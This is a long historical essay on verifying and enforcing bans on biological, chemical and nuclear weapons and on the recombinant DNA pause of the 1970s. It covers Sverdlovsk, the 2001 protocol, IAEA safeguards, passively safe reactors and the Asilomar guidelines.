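The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded the work just as the Americans stopped. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the expansion partly to biologists who wanted money for genetic engineering, in which their country lagged, and chose to "play the military card". In 1971 they told the Communist Party's Central Committee that genetic engineering could improve weapons, though the Ministry of Defence was not especially enthusiastic.

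Others may have seen an opportunity to get ahead of a rival that had disarmed. American intelligence may have encouraged them too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that until mid-1971 the FBI and the army fed Soviet agents false hints that the United States still had a secret programme, a deception that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake". The effect of this deception is uncertain, since CISSM's slides note that the available Politburo papers never mention it.

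The new programme ran largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports five military facilities and a complex of nearly 50 institutes and production plants, some under the cover of the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was ready to make anthrax by the ton.

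Managers told outsiders that the institutes did civilian work, which made up about 15% of what they did. Staff with more access were told that they were defending the country against biological attack, and only a few officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a Siberian institute with 4,200 employees, 30 people officially knew. One senior scientist later remarked that many of the others must have guessed. But Soviet scientists had no safe way to report a violation, and no senior insider reached the West until 1989. Whether scientists will blow the whistle, as Joy hopes, depends heavily on the country they live in.

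### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

The clearest outward sign of the programme was an accident in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, where anthrax killed at least 66 people in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the meat explanation in the United States. Meselson and several colleagues thought it plausible but wanted more evidence.

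Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) they reconstructed the outbreak from a list of families who had received compensation, interviews with relatives, gravestones and notes that pathologists had kept. They mapped where 66 patients, including some survivors, had probably been during the day. On their map, 60 of the patients were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city.

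Five patients who lived and worked outside the area had attended reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April at the army base next to the laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, as far as 50 km away. According to airport weather records, 2 April was the only day from the start of the classes to the first recorded illness when the wind blew along that line. A food-borne outbreak could hardly have produced this pattern, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory.

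This detective work could not by itself establish a breach of the treaty, because the map showed where the anthrax came from but not what it was for. Officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a vaccine, which the Convention allows, and only documents and witnesses could show whether that was true.

### Knowing and doing something about it

The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times about Sverdlovsk, and Soviet diplomats replied that the protests were harming the Convention. Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, the journalist Hoffman (2010) uses internal Soviet papers to describe what followed.

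President Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta that December but did not raise the subject. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed a little more openness about Sverdlovsk, but the defence minister objected and the ministry backed down. The American and British ambassadors protested in private in May. That August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to a meeting with his American counterpart carrying talking points that read "We have no biological weapons". When a senior Biopreparat official, Ken Alibek, delivered the reply to the ambassadors' protest, a deputy foreign minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

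The American and British governments kept the dispute quiet because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was losing control of his country while negotiating over Germany and nuclear weapons. Their experts visited several sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. In 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. That September Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain admitting the violation and promising access to its military laboratories. Further visits followed until Russian officials stalled them, partly by demanding access to American military laboratories abroad. The arrangement had ended by 1996. Zilinskas reports that officials under Vladimir Putin again describe the Soviet work as defensive, and that the military institutes remain closed to outsiders.

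Detection therefore took about 17 years from the signing of the treaty, and it did not bring compliance. The programme continued for more than two years after Pasechnik's defection, although two powerful governments knew about it. Moscow admitted to the programme only after a change of regime. An inspectorate might have found the evidence earlier, but its reports would have gone to the same governments, which also wanted other things from Moscow.

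But the prospect of inspection did influence Soviet leaders. According to CISSM's slides, the Politburo discussed biological weapons in 1986 because the chemical weapons treaty then being negotiated would bring foreign visitors to Soviet sites. The Politburo set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the equipment for filling bombs, but the military repeatedly won extensions, and advanced research, which is easier to hide, continued.

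### The protocol of 2001

Members of the Convention began studying verification in 1991 and spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a protocol to add it. Under the chairman's final draft, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants. A new organization would have visited some of these sites at random, asked for clarification of doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no amendment could fix it.

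He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, since a weapons programme could fit in a small undeclared building. Supporters replied that it did not have to catch every cheat. They said a government that had to keep its declarations consistent for years, and might face an investigation at short notice, would find cheating riskier and more expensive. The Politburo's behaviour in 1986 supports their argument, as does the experience of Iraq. UN inspectors there, who had exceptional powers after the 1991 war, used import records to help force the government to admit in 1995 that it had made biological agents. But the protocol's inspectors would have had much weaker powers.

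Mahley also warned that inspectors would endanger commercial secrets, and honest companies could come under suspicion. Suppose one plant in a thousand makes weapons, and a visit raises suspicion at 80% of guilty plants and 5% of innocent ones. Visiting all thousand would probably identify the guilty plant, but would also cast suspicion on about fifty innocent ones. Requiring a second suspicious visit would reduce the fifty to two or three, if that visit were equally accurate and its errors were independent, but the guilty plant would have a 36% chance of passing at least one of the two. The protocol's defenders pointed out that owners could limit what inspectors saw, as chemical companies already did. That protects secrets but makes inspections somewhat less accurate.

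The objection about defence was harder to answer. The United States did not want to reveal weaknesses in its protection against biological attack. Critics replied that secret defensive work makes other countries suspicious. That September, the *New York Times* reported on secret American projects that came close to the limits of the treaty. Letters containing anthrax then killed five Americans, and the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. Routine visits would probably not have stopped an insider with legitimate access.

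The protocol might have failed even with American consent, since China, Iran and others also had objections to the text. But the United States went beyond asking for changes and tried that December to end the negotiators' mandate. Talks on legally binding verification then stopped for two decades. Mahley made a good case that the protocol could not prove compliance, but his argument that it was worse than having no protocol was much weaker.

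### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines the offence by purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals that inspectors use to decide where to look. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects the factories routinely and watches the weapons being destroyed. A member can also demand a surprise inspection of another, though none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

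By July 2023 eight countries had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Russia had destroyed none of its declared stockpile by April 2001 and finished in 2017. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones, because an army needs large quantities of them and cannot quickly regrow a stockpile from a small sample.

A state can leave weapons out of its declaration. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Yet investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate that year. OPCW members then gave the OPCW itself the power to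 assign blame, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Inspectors did not get a cooperative government until after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. By then they suspected more than a hundred sites, several times the number he had declared.

Inspection in Syria removed a large chemical arsenal and produced public findings of guilt, neither of which the biological treaty achieved with the Soviet Union. But it did not stop the Syrian government, which had a powerful protector and was fighting for survival, from using chemical weapons.

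### The talks in late 2026

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda and created a working group to strengthen the treaty. When the group's ninth session ended on 21 August 2026, 93.5% of the draft text was agreed or provisionally agreed (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The group has five working days left, scheduled for 7 to 11 December (United Nations, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The next review conference is due in 2027.

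Even an agreement in December would not create an inspectorate. The draft would set up mechanisms for scientific advice and international cooperation, but the delegates' compromise on verification concerns only what further discussions might cover.

### Failure or success?

Leitenberg and Zilinskas draw the harsher conclusion that without verification, a state can cheat on an arms treaty for 18 years. The case also partly supports Max More's warning about disarming the responsible. The United States gave up its biological weapons openly, and the Soviet Union took advantage. But this did the United States little harm, because it still had nuclear weapons.

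The ban looks more successful when judged by how few countries have followed the Soviet example. Nearly every state belongs to the Convention, and none defends having biological weapons. The American government accuses Russia and North Korea of maintaining offensive programmes, which both deny. The ban also made the Soviet weapons less useful, because the government could not openly deter anyone with weapons it denied having. Historians still do not know whom the Soviet military meant to attack, or in what circumstances.

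The norm against biological weapons has survived, but the treaty probably deserves less credit for this than the kinder reading suggests. Many governments may have avoided the weapons for Nixon's reasons, and would have done so without a treaty. Those reasons could weaken if biotechnology made the weapons more predictable and easier to aim. The treaty would then have to restrain governments that wanted them, and the Soviet case suggests it would do this badly.

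## Nuclear energy: international ownership, inspection and safer reactors

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, nuclear energy has hundreds. But the first Americans to study nuclear inspection closely for their government expected inspection alone to fail. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to work out how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war, and three company executives. In about seven weeks they wrote what historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

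### Why inspectors alone would fail

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first tried to design an inspection system but gave up because most of the work that leads to electricity also leads to a bomb. Mined uranium can be used for either purpose, and a reactor that gets heat from uranium also makes plutonium, which can be used in a weapon. If governments were allowed to do all this and promised only not to take the last steps toward a bomb, inspectors would have to find out what they intended.

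Inspection would also be an enormous job. The board cited an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through barriers, would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to keep track of scientists, and probably students, as well as instruments. Few able people would want to spend a career looking for bad faith in others, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon be unable to recognize a new kind of factory.

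But the board considered national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty". Even if two countries had signed in good faith, a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start secret work itself, and its legal plants would already have given it most of what it needed to build a bomb.

### Ownership instead of promises

The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would control every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest, partly under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually building certain power stations.

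This division would make breaches much easier to recognize. If only the authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be illegal, whatever its owner meant to do with the ore. The biological treaty has no such simple test. The plan was conceivable because nuclear energy depends on uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. The board admitted that a government might hide one illegal operation but thought no government could hide the whole effort from mine to bomb.

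The authority could not have stopped a host country from seizing its plants. The board therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The plan ultimately relied on the threat that other countries would rearm too, though a seizure would give them more warning than a secret weapons programme would.

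### Denatured fuel

The board also counted on a technical safeguard called "denaturing". Uranium and plutonium occur as isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights, and only some isotopes make good explosives. Denaturing meant mixing in an isotope that makes the material unsuitable for bombs but leaves it usable as fuel. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes again. The board estimated that a government diverting the denatured fuel of one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

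Press coverage made denaturing sound like a solution. In April twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and one other member of the board, issued a correction, included in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They thought a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material, but perhaps only months if it already had a secret plant. They wrote that denaturing could help a system of control but could not replace one.

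The board had acknowledged that the plants needed to make denatured fuel could also make bomb material, so every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor. Barnard and colleagues concluded that nobody could devise an atomic energy programme that would prevent its operators from making weapons if they wanted to.

Denaturing later worked rather well for uranium but not for plutonium. Most governments treat uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as impractical for a bomb, though some specialists think that limit is too high. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium that it described as reactor-grade.

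### Baruch's penalties and Stalin's bomb

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left punishment out of the plan because they did not want to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought a ban without punishment was worthless. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and said that no country should be able to veto them. He argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, so there would be no time for a long debate.

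Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and then discuss how to check compliance. That would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. The American plan would have let inspectors and geologists into the Soviet Union while the United States still had bombs, since the consultants had left open when it should stop making them.

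The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, reported from the meeting that the vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

Baruch's rigidity annoyed even friendly governments, including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, according to Time's *Atomic Age*. But a more tactful American would probably have failed too. The documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. The Soviet Union first tested one in 1949. Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection late in 1946, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko said forty years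 later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

### The arrangement the consultants had rejected

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with much weaker powers. It promotes and inspects nuclear energy but does not own the mines or plants. Its founders knew about the link between peaceful nuclear technology and weapons that had been the problem in 1946. The agency's early safeguards rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), describe peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material.

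The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires most countries to accept inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they may develop nuclear energy, and the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The preamble refers to "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind" by a nuclear war (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

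The five nuclear-weapon states face much lighter inspection. They offer selected facilities to the agency and may withdraw material from its supervision, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items. Governments left enrichment plants and reactors under national control and sent inspectors to watch them, an arrangement the consultants had warned against.

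### How much material, and how fast

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so they need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA calls this a significant quantity, the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. Inspectors also need to know how quickly a government could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The agency's estimates of this time assume that the government has already secretly built and tested everything else it needs.

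| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The 8 kg applies to nearly all plutonium, whatever its mixture of isotopes, so the agency gives almost no credit for denaturing it.

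The time it takes to detect a diversion should roughly match these conversion times, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. If inspectors come every *d* days and need *a* days to analyse the results, someone who diverts material just after a visit has *d* + *a* days before anyone notices. With monthly visits and a week of analysis, that is 37 days. This is early enough for most used fuel, which takes one to three months to convert, but far too late for plutonium metal.

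Sampling causes a different problem. An assembly of used fuel from a typical power reactor contains about 5 kg of plutonium, so a government needs only two for a significant quantity. Suppose it replaces two of the 500 assemblies in a storage pool with dummies. Inspectors who test 50 at random have a 19% chance of finding a dummy, and they would have to test nearly 150 for an even chance. Cameras and seals are much cheaper, because they show whether anyone has moved the fuel since the last visit. Liquids and powders are harder to watch. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. (Some proposals for controlling AI would count advanced chips instead.)

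The thresholds are also high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. He estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. Its members have been reluctant to pay for that, so the official figure partly reflects what governments will spend on inspectors.

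### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

In the 1980s Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, passed regular inspections of its declared nuclear material while secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at the site being inspected. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency visit undeclared places and collect environmental samples. In early 2003 inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and the United States and its allies invaded even though the inspectors were right.

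The International Atomic Energy Agency detected North Korea's breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, fourteen years before the country's first nuclear test. The government had declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples pointed to several separations. North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production until 2002. The government then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. No other government was willing to accept the possible consequences of stopping the weapons programme.

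Iran kept much of its enrichment work secret until 2002 and has always denied wanting a bomb. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited enrichment to 3.67% uranium-235 and accepted unusually close inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while the agency was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%.

The percentages understate how much this matters, because most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. On the standard calculation, which assumes the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, reaching 3.67% takes about 64% of the separating work needed for weapons-grade uranium at 90%. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of that work, and reaching 60% takes about 98%.

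On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. By the agency's estimate, Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten significant quantities. The bombing damaged the enrichment plants, but Iran also suspended cooperation with the agency, which reported in November 2025 that it had been unable to verify the stock since the attacks.

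These cases show that the consultants were partly right. Iran's legal enrichment plants brought it close to a bomb, as the consultants had predicted, and inspectors could not determine what its government intended. But the consultants were too pessimistic about how far nuclear weapons would spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today. Alliances with the United States, the cost of a bomb and pressure on suppliers probably explain much of the slower spread. Inspection also made it easier for governments to forgo a bomb, because it gave them some assurance that their neighbours were not building one.

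### Reactors that cool themselves

Nuclear engineers were meanwhile trying to remove a different hazard, the risk that fuel melts after a reactor shuts down. Radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6 or 7% of full power. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, pumps have to carry this heat away. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami disabled the backup power, and three reactor cores melted.

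Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory for 18 years and helped develop water-cooled reactors, came to think the industry needed better ones. In a 1984 article in *Science*, he and Irving Spiewak called for "inherently safe" reactors that would rely on physics and chemistry rather than on people or machinery that might fail. One Swedish design put the core in a pool of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. If the pumps failed, the pool water would flow into the core by itself, stopping the reaction and removing the heat.

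Weinberg and Spiewak accepted that existing reactors were about as safe as other large power sources, such as hydroelectric dams, but worried about a world with many more reactors. An official American study in 1975 had estimated the risk of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a core would melt every 50 years with 400 reactors, and every four years with 5,000. The estimate was optimistic, since power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and at least five cores have melted, in three accidents.

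The best large-scale test of Weinberg's idea took place at the HTR-PM, a power station at Shidao Bay in eastern China. Each of its two reactors holds about 420,000 graphite balls, which contain tiny uranium particles coated in ceramic. Helium carries the heat away. The core produces about a thirtieth as much heat per cubic metre as an ordinary water-cooled core, and the chain reaction weakens as the fuel gets hotter. If the helium stops flowing, the remaining heat should escape through the graphite and the steel vessel before the coatings fail.

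In August and September 2023, engineers ran each reactor in turn at 200 megawatts of heat, 80% of its rated power, and cut power to its cooling systems. Zuoyi Zhang and colleagues reported in the journal *Joule* in 2024 that both reactors cooled naturally, without emergency cooling, and that temperatures stabilized within about 35 hours. This is strong evidence that the reactors can withstand one important kind of accident, a loss of active cooling, at that power level. The engineers did not test what happens when a pipe breaks or air enters the hot core, which would be a harder test.

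The design is not fully inherently safe by Kletz's strict standard, because the radioactive material is still there and the ceramic coatings are a passive barrier around it. The safety is also expensive, because a core with so little heat per cubic metre has to be large for its output. The station took nine years to build, and its two reactors together supply about 210 megawatts of electricity, roughly a fifth of what one large conventional reactor produces.

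### What a meltdown-proof reactor leaves possible

None of this prevents a government from making a bomb. Enriching uranium to about 8.5% uranium-235, the level in the HTR-PM's fuel, takes about four-fifths of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade. The fuel balls would be an awkward source of this uranium. A fresh ball contains about 7 grams, so a significant quantity would take around 126,000 balls, weighing about 25 tonnes. A government that owns the plant that enriches the uranium has a much easier route, because it can keep enriching past 8.5%.

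North Korea made its first plutonium in a small gas-cooled graphite reactor at Yongbyon. Even if engineers had redesigned that reactor so that it could never melt down, its used fuel would still have contained plutonium for a bomb.

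## Recombinant DNA: a pause that ended in safer design

Genetic engineering never required a scarce material like uranium. By 1973 a biologist with ordinary laboratory equipment could use enzymes to cut DNA from two unrelated organisms, join the pieces and put the result into a bacterium, which copied it each time it divided. Biologists call the joined molecule recombinant DNA. The usual carrier, or vector, was a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut.

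Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of recombinant DNA. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already shelved his plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli* after colleagues objected.

### The letter and the conference

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Because *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, the eleven signatories feared that a new gene might spread from a laboratory worker's gut. They asked only for caution in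 experiments with other animal DNA.

The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. Their moratorium was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

That meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The 150 people there included 52 scientists from 15 foreign countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported agreement that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Precautions would start strict and change as knowledge improved.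 Scientists would continue to defer cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

The conference had not met the letter's first condition. Participants found the risks extremely hard to evaluate, and little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside. They relied instead on the second condition, especially the idea that biologists could breed hosts and vectors unable to multiply outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected these hosts and vectors to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", but they were still being developed, so experiments that required them, such as cloning random fragments of mammalian DNA, had to wait.

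### Matching the barriers to the hazard

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes two scales. The first covers physical containment:

- P1 is an ordinary laboratory with standard microbiological practice.
- P2 adds limited access and safety cabinets for work that produces a lot of airborne droplets.
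- P3 is a laboratory separated from public areas, with air flowing inward.
- P4 is a sealed facility with airlocks, showers and treatment of air and waste, of the kind built for the most dangerous microbes.

The second scale covers biological containment, meaning the use of hosts and vectors with little ability to survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, with plasmids that cannot transfer themselves to other bacteria. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the host or the vector until no more than about one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 set the same standard but required tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

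Each experiment needed a level on both scales. The requirements below applied to random mixtures of an organism's DNA fragments, which might include unknown harmful genes.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Plants without known toxins or diseases | P2 with EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates without potent toxins | P2 with EK2 |
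| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 with EK2 |
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Smallpox virus, genes for botulinum toxin | Prohibited |

The guidelines ranked DNA from close relatives of humans as more dangerous because a bacterium might use it to make a hormone or another protein that acts on people, and because the source tissue might carry viruses that infect people. They allowed lower containment for primate DNA from embryonic tissue, which is less likely to carry viruses. A researcher who purified a fragment to 99% and showed that it had no harmful genes could lower containment by one level on either scale.

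The levels looked more exact than the available knowledge justified. In the guidelines, reprinted in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the advisory committee conceded that hazards could for the moment only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". The committee voted eight to four on whether embryonic DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates could go into an EK1 host.

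### A bacterium that could not live outside

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama and a member of the committee, bred the best-known EK2 host. He named it chi-1776 for the bicentennial of American independence. The strain cannot make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall that human tissue does not contain. If it grows without a supply, it can't complete the wall and bursts. It also needs thymine or thymidine to make DNA. Bile in the gut and detergents in sewage also harm it, according to the patent *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*.

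Curtiss needed several defects because a mutation can repair one. If one cell in a million recovers from each of two independent defects, only one in a trillion recovers from both. The foreign DNA might also escape by moving into a healthier bacterium, so the plasmid carrying it had to be one that could not transfer itself.

The survival standard gave good protection against small accidents. Singer says a typical accident involves a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If a worker swallowed a thousand, and each had a one in 100 million chance of preserving the foreign DNA, the chance that any would do so was about one in 100,000. But a litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion cells. If somebody poured that down a drain, the same standard would allow about 10,000 survivors. Physical barriers and limits on volume therefore still mattered.

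The strain, chi-1776, was hard to work with. DSMZ's *DSM 3804*, a German culture collection's entry for it, gives a growing temperature of 30°C because the strain tolerates 37°C badly, though most *E. coli* thrive at 37°C. It is also sensitive to ultraviolet light and traces of detergent, so badly rinsed glassware could ruin an experiment. It did take up foreign DNA readily, and its fragile cells made the DNA easy to recover. But NIH director Donald Fredrickson warned that such "crippled organisms" might struggle to grow even in the laboratory, and that some important research might be impossible with them.

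By January 1977, almost two years after Asilomar, NIH had certified chi-1776 for use with two plasmids. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system, and Fredrickson acknowledged that experiments requiring one were in practice under a moratorium.

By Kletz's strict standard, chi-1776 was passive protection rather than inherent safety, because the bacterium still carried the foreign gene. But the protection was built into the bacterium, so it did not depend on anyone remembering to close a lab door.

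### Why the pause held

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the 1974 moratorium "universally observed", although many scientists protested. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim can only mean that no breach came to light. Academic biologists had little reason to cheat in secret, because they earn credit by publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach to the people who reviewed their papers and grant applications. But the Soviet weapons scientists who were taking up genetic engineering in the same years did not need to publish.

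Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, so the people best placed to proceed first had promised to wait. The community also had institutions outside the United States. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) argue that historians have neglected the European Molecular Biology Organization, which helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

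The pause was short and covered little. Suppose fifty laboratories could have done the forbidden work, each with a 1% chance of breaking the ban in any year. The ban would have had about a 75% chance of lasting the seven months from the letter to Asilomar, but less than a 1% chance of lasting ten years. Scientists also knew that a meeting would soon decide what came next, so those who disliked the moratorium could wait and argue their case there.

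Once the guidelines replaced the pause, NIH could withdraw funding from grantees who broke them. Several other agencies, including the Department of Defense, adopted the same rules for their grantees. Compliance was voluntary for private companies. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies, in 1976, and by then the rewards for being first were growing. A pause called in 1977 would therefore have had to restrain investors as well as professors. Early that year, a team at Boyer's university that was racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the breach became public only months later.

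### Why the rules were relaxed

NIH first loosened the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. Congressional Research Service (1982) describes the next steps. From early 1980, many scientists working with *E. coli* K-12, the host used in about 80% of studies, had to notify only a local safety committee instead of NIH. That November NIH lowered the physical containment requirements, and in July 1981 its advisory committee voted to exempt research with K-12 and a few other hosts. Most K-12 work remains exempt today.

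Much of the evidence concerned K-12 itself. Decades in the laboratory had left it poorly suited to the gut, and it usually did not settle there even when people swallowed large doses. The University of Georgia's *Escherichia coli strains and the NIH Guidelines* explains that it lacks surface structures that other strains use to attach to the gut lining. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. Curtiss had supported the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine records that he came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless and asked for looser rules.

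Competition with other bacteria was another reason for confidence. NIH had calculated that a modified strain that made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its natural rival would fall to one cell in a million in 207 generations, or little more than a week if the bacteria divide hourly. The argument fails for a gene that helps the bacterium carrying it, such as one for antibiotic resistance in a patient taking the antibiotic.

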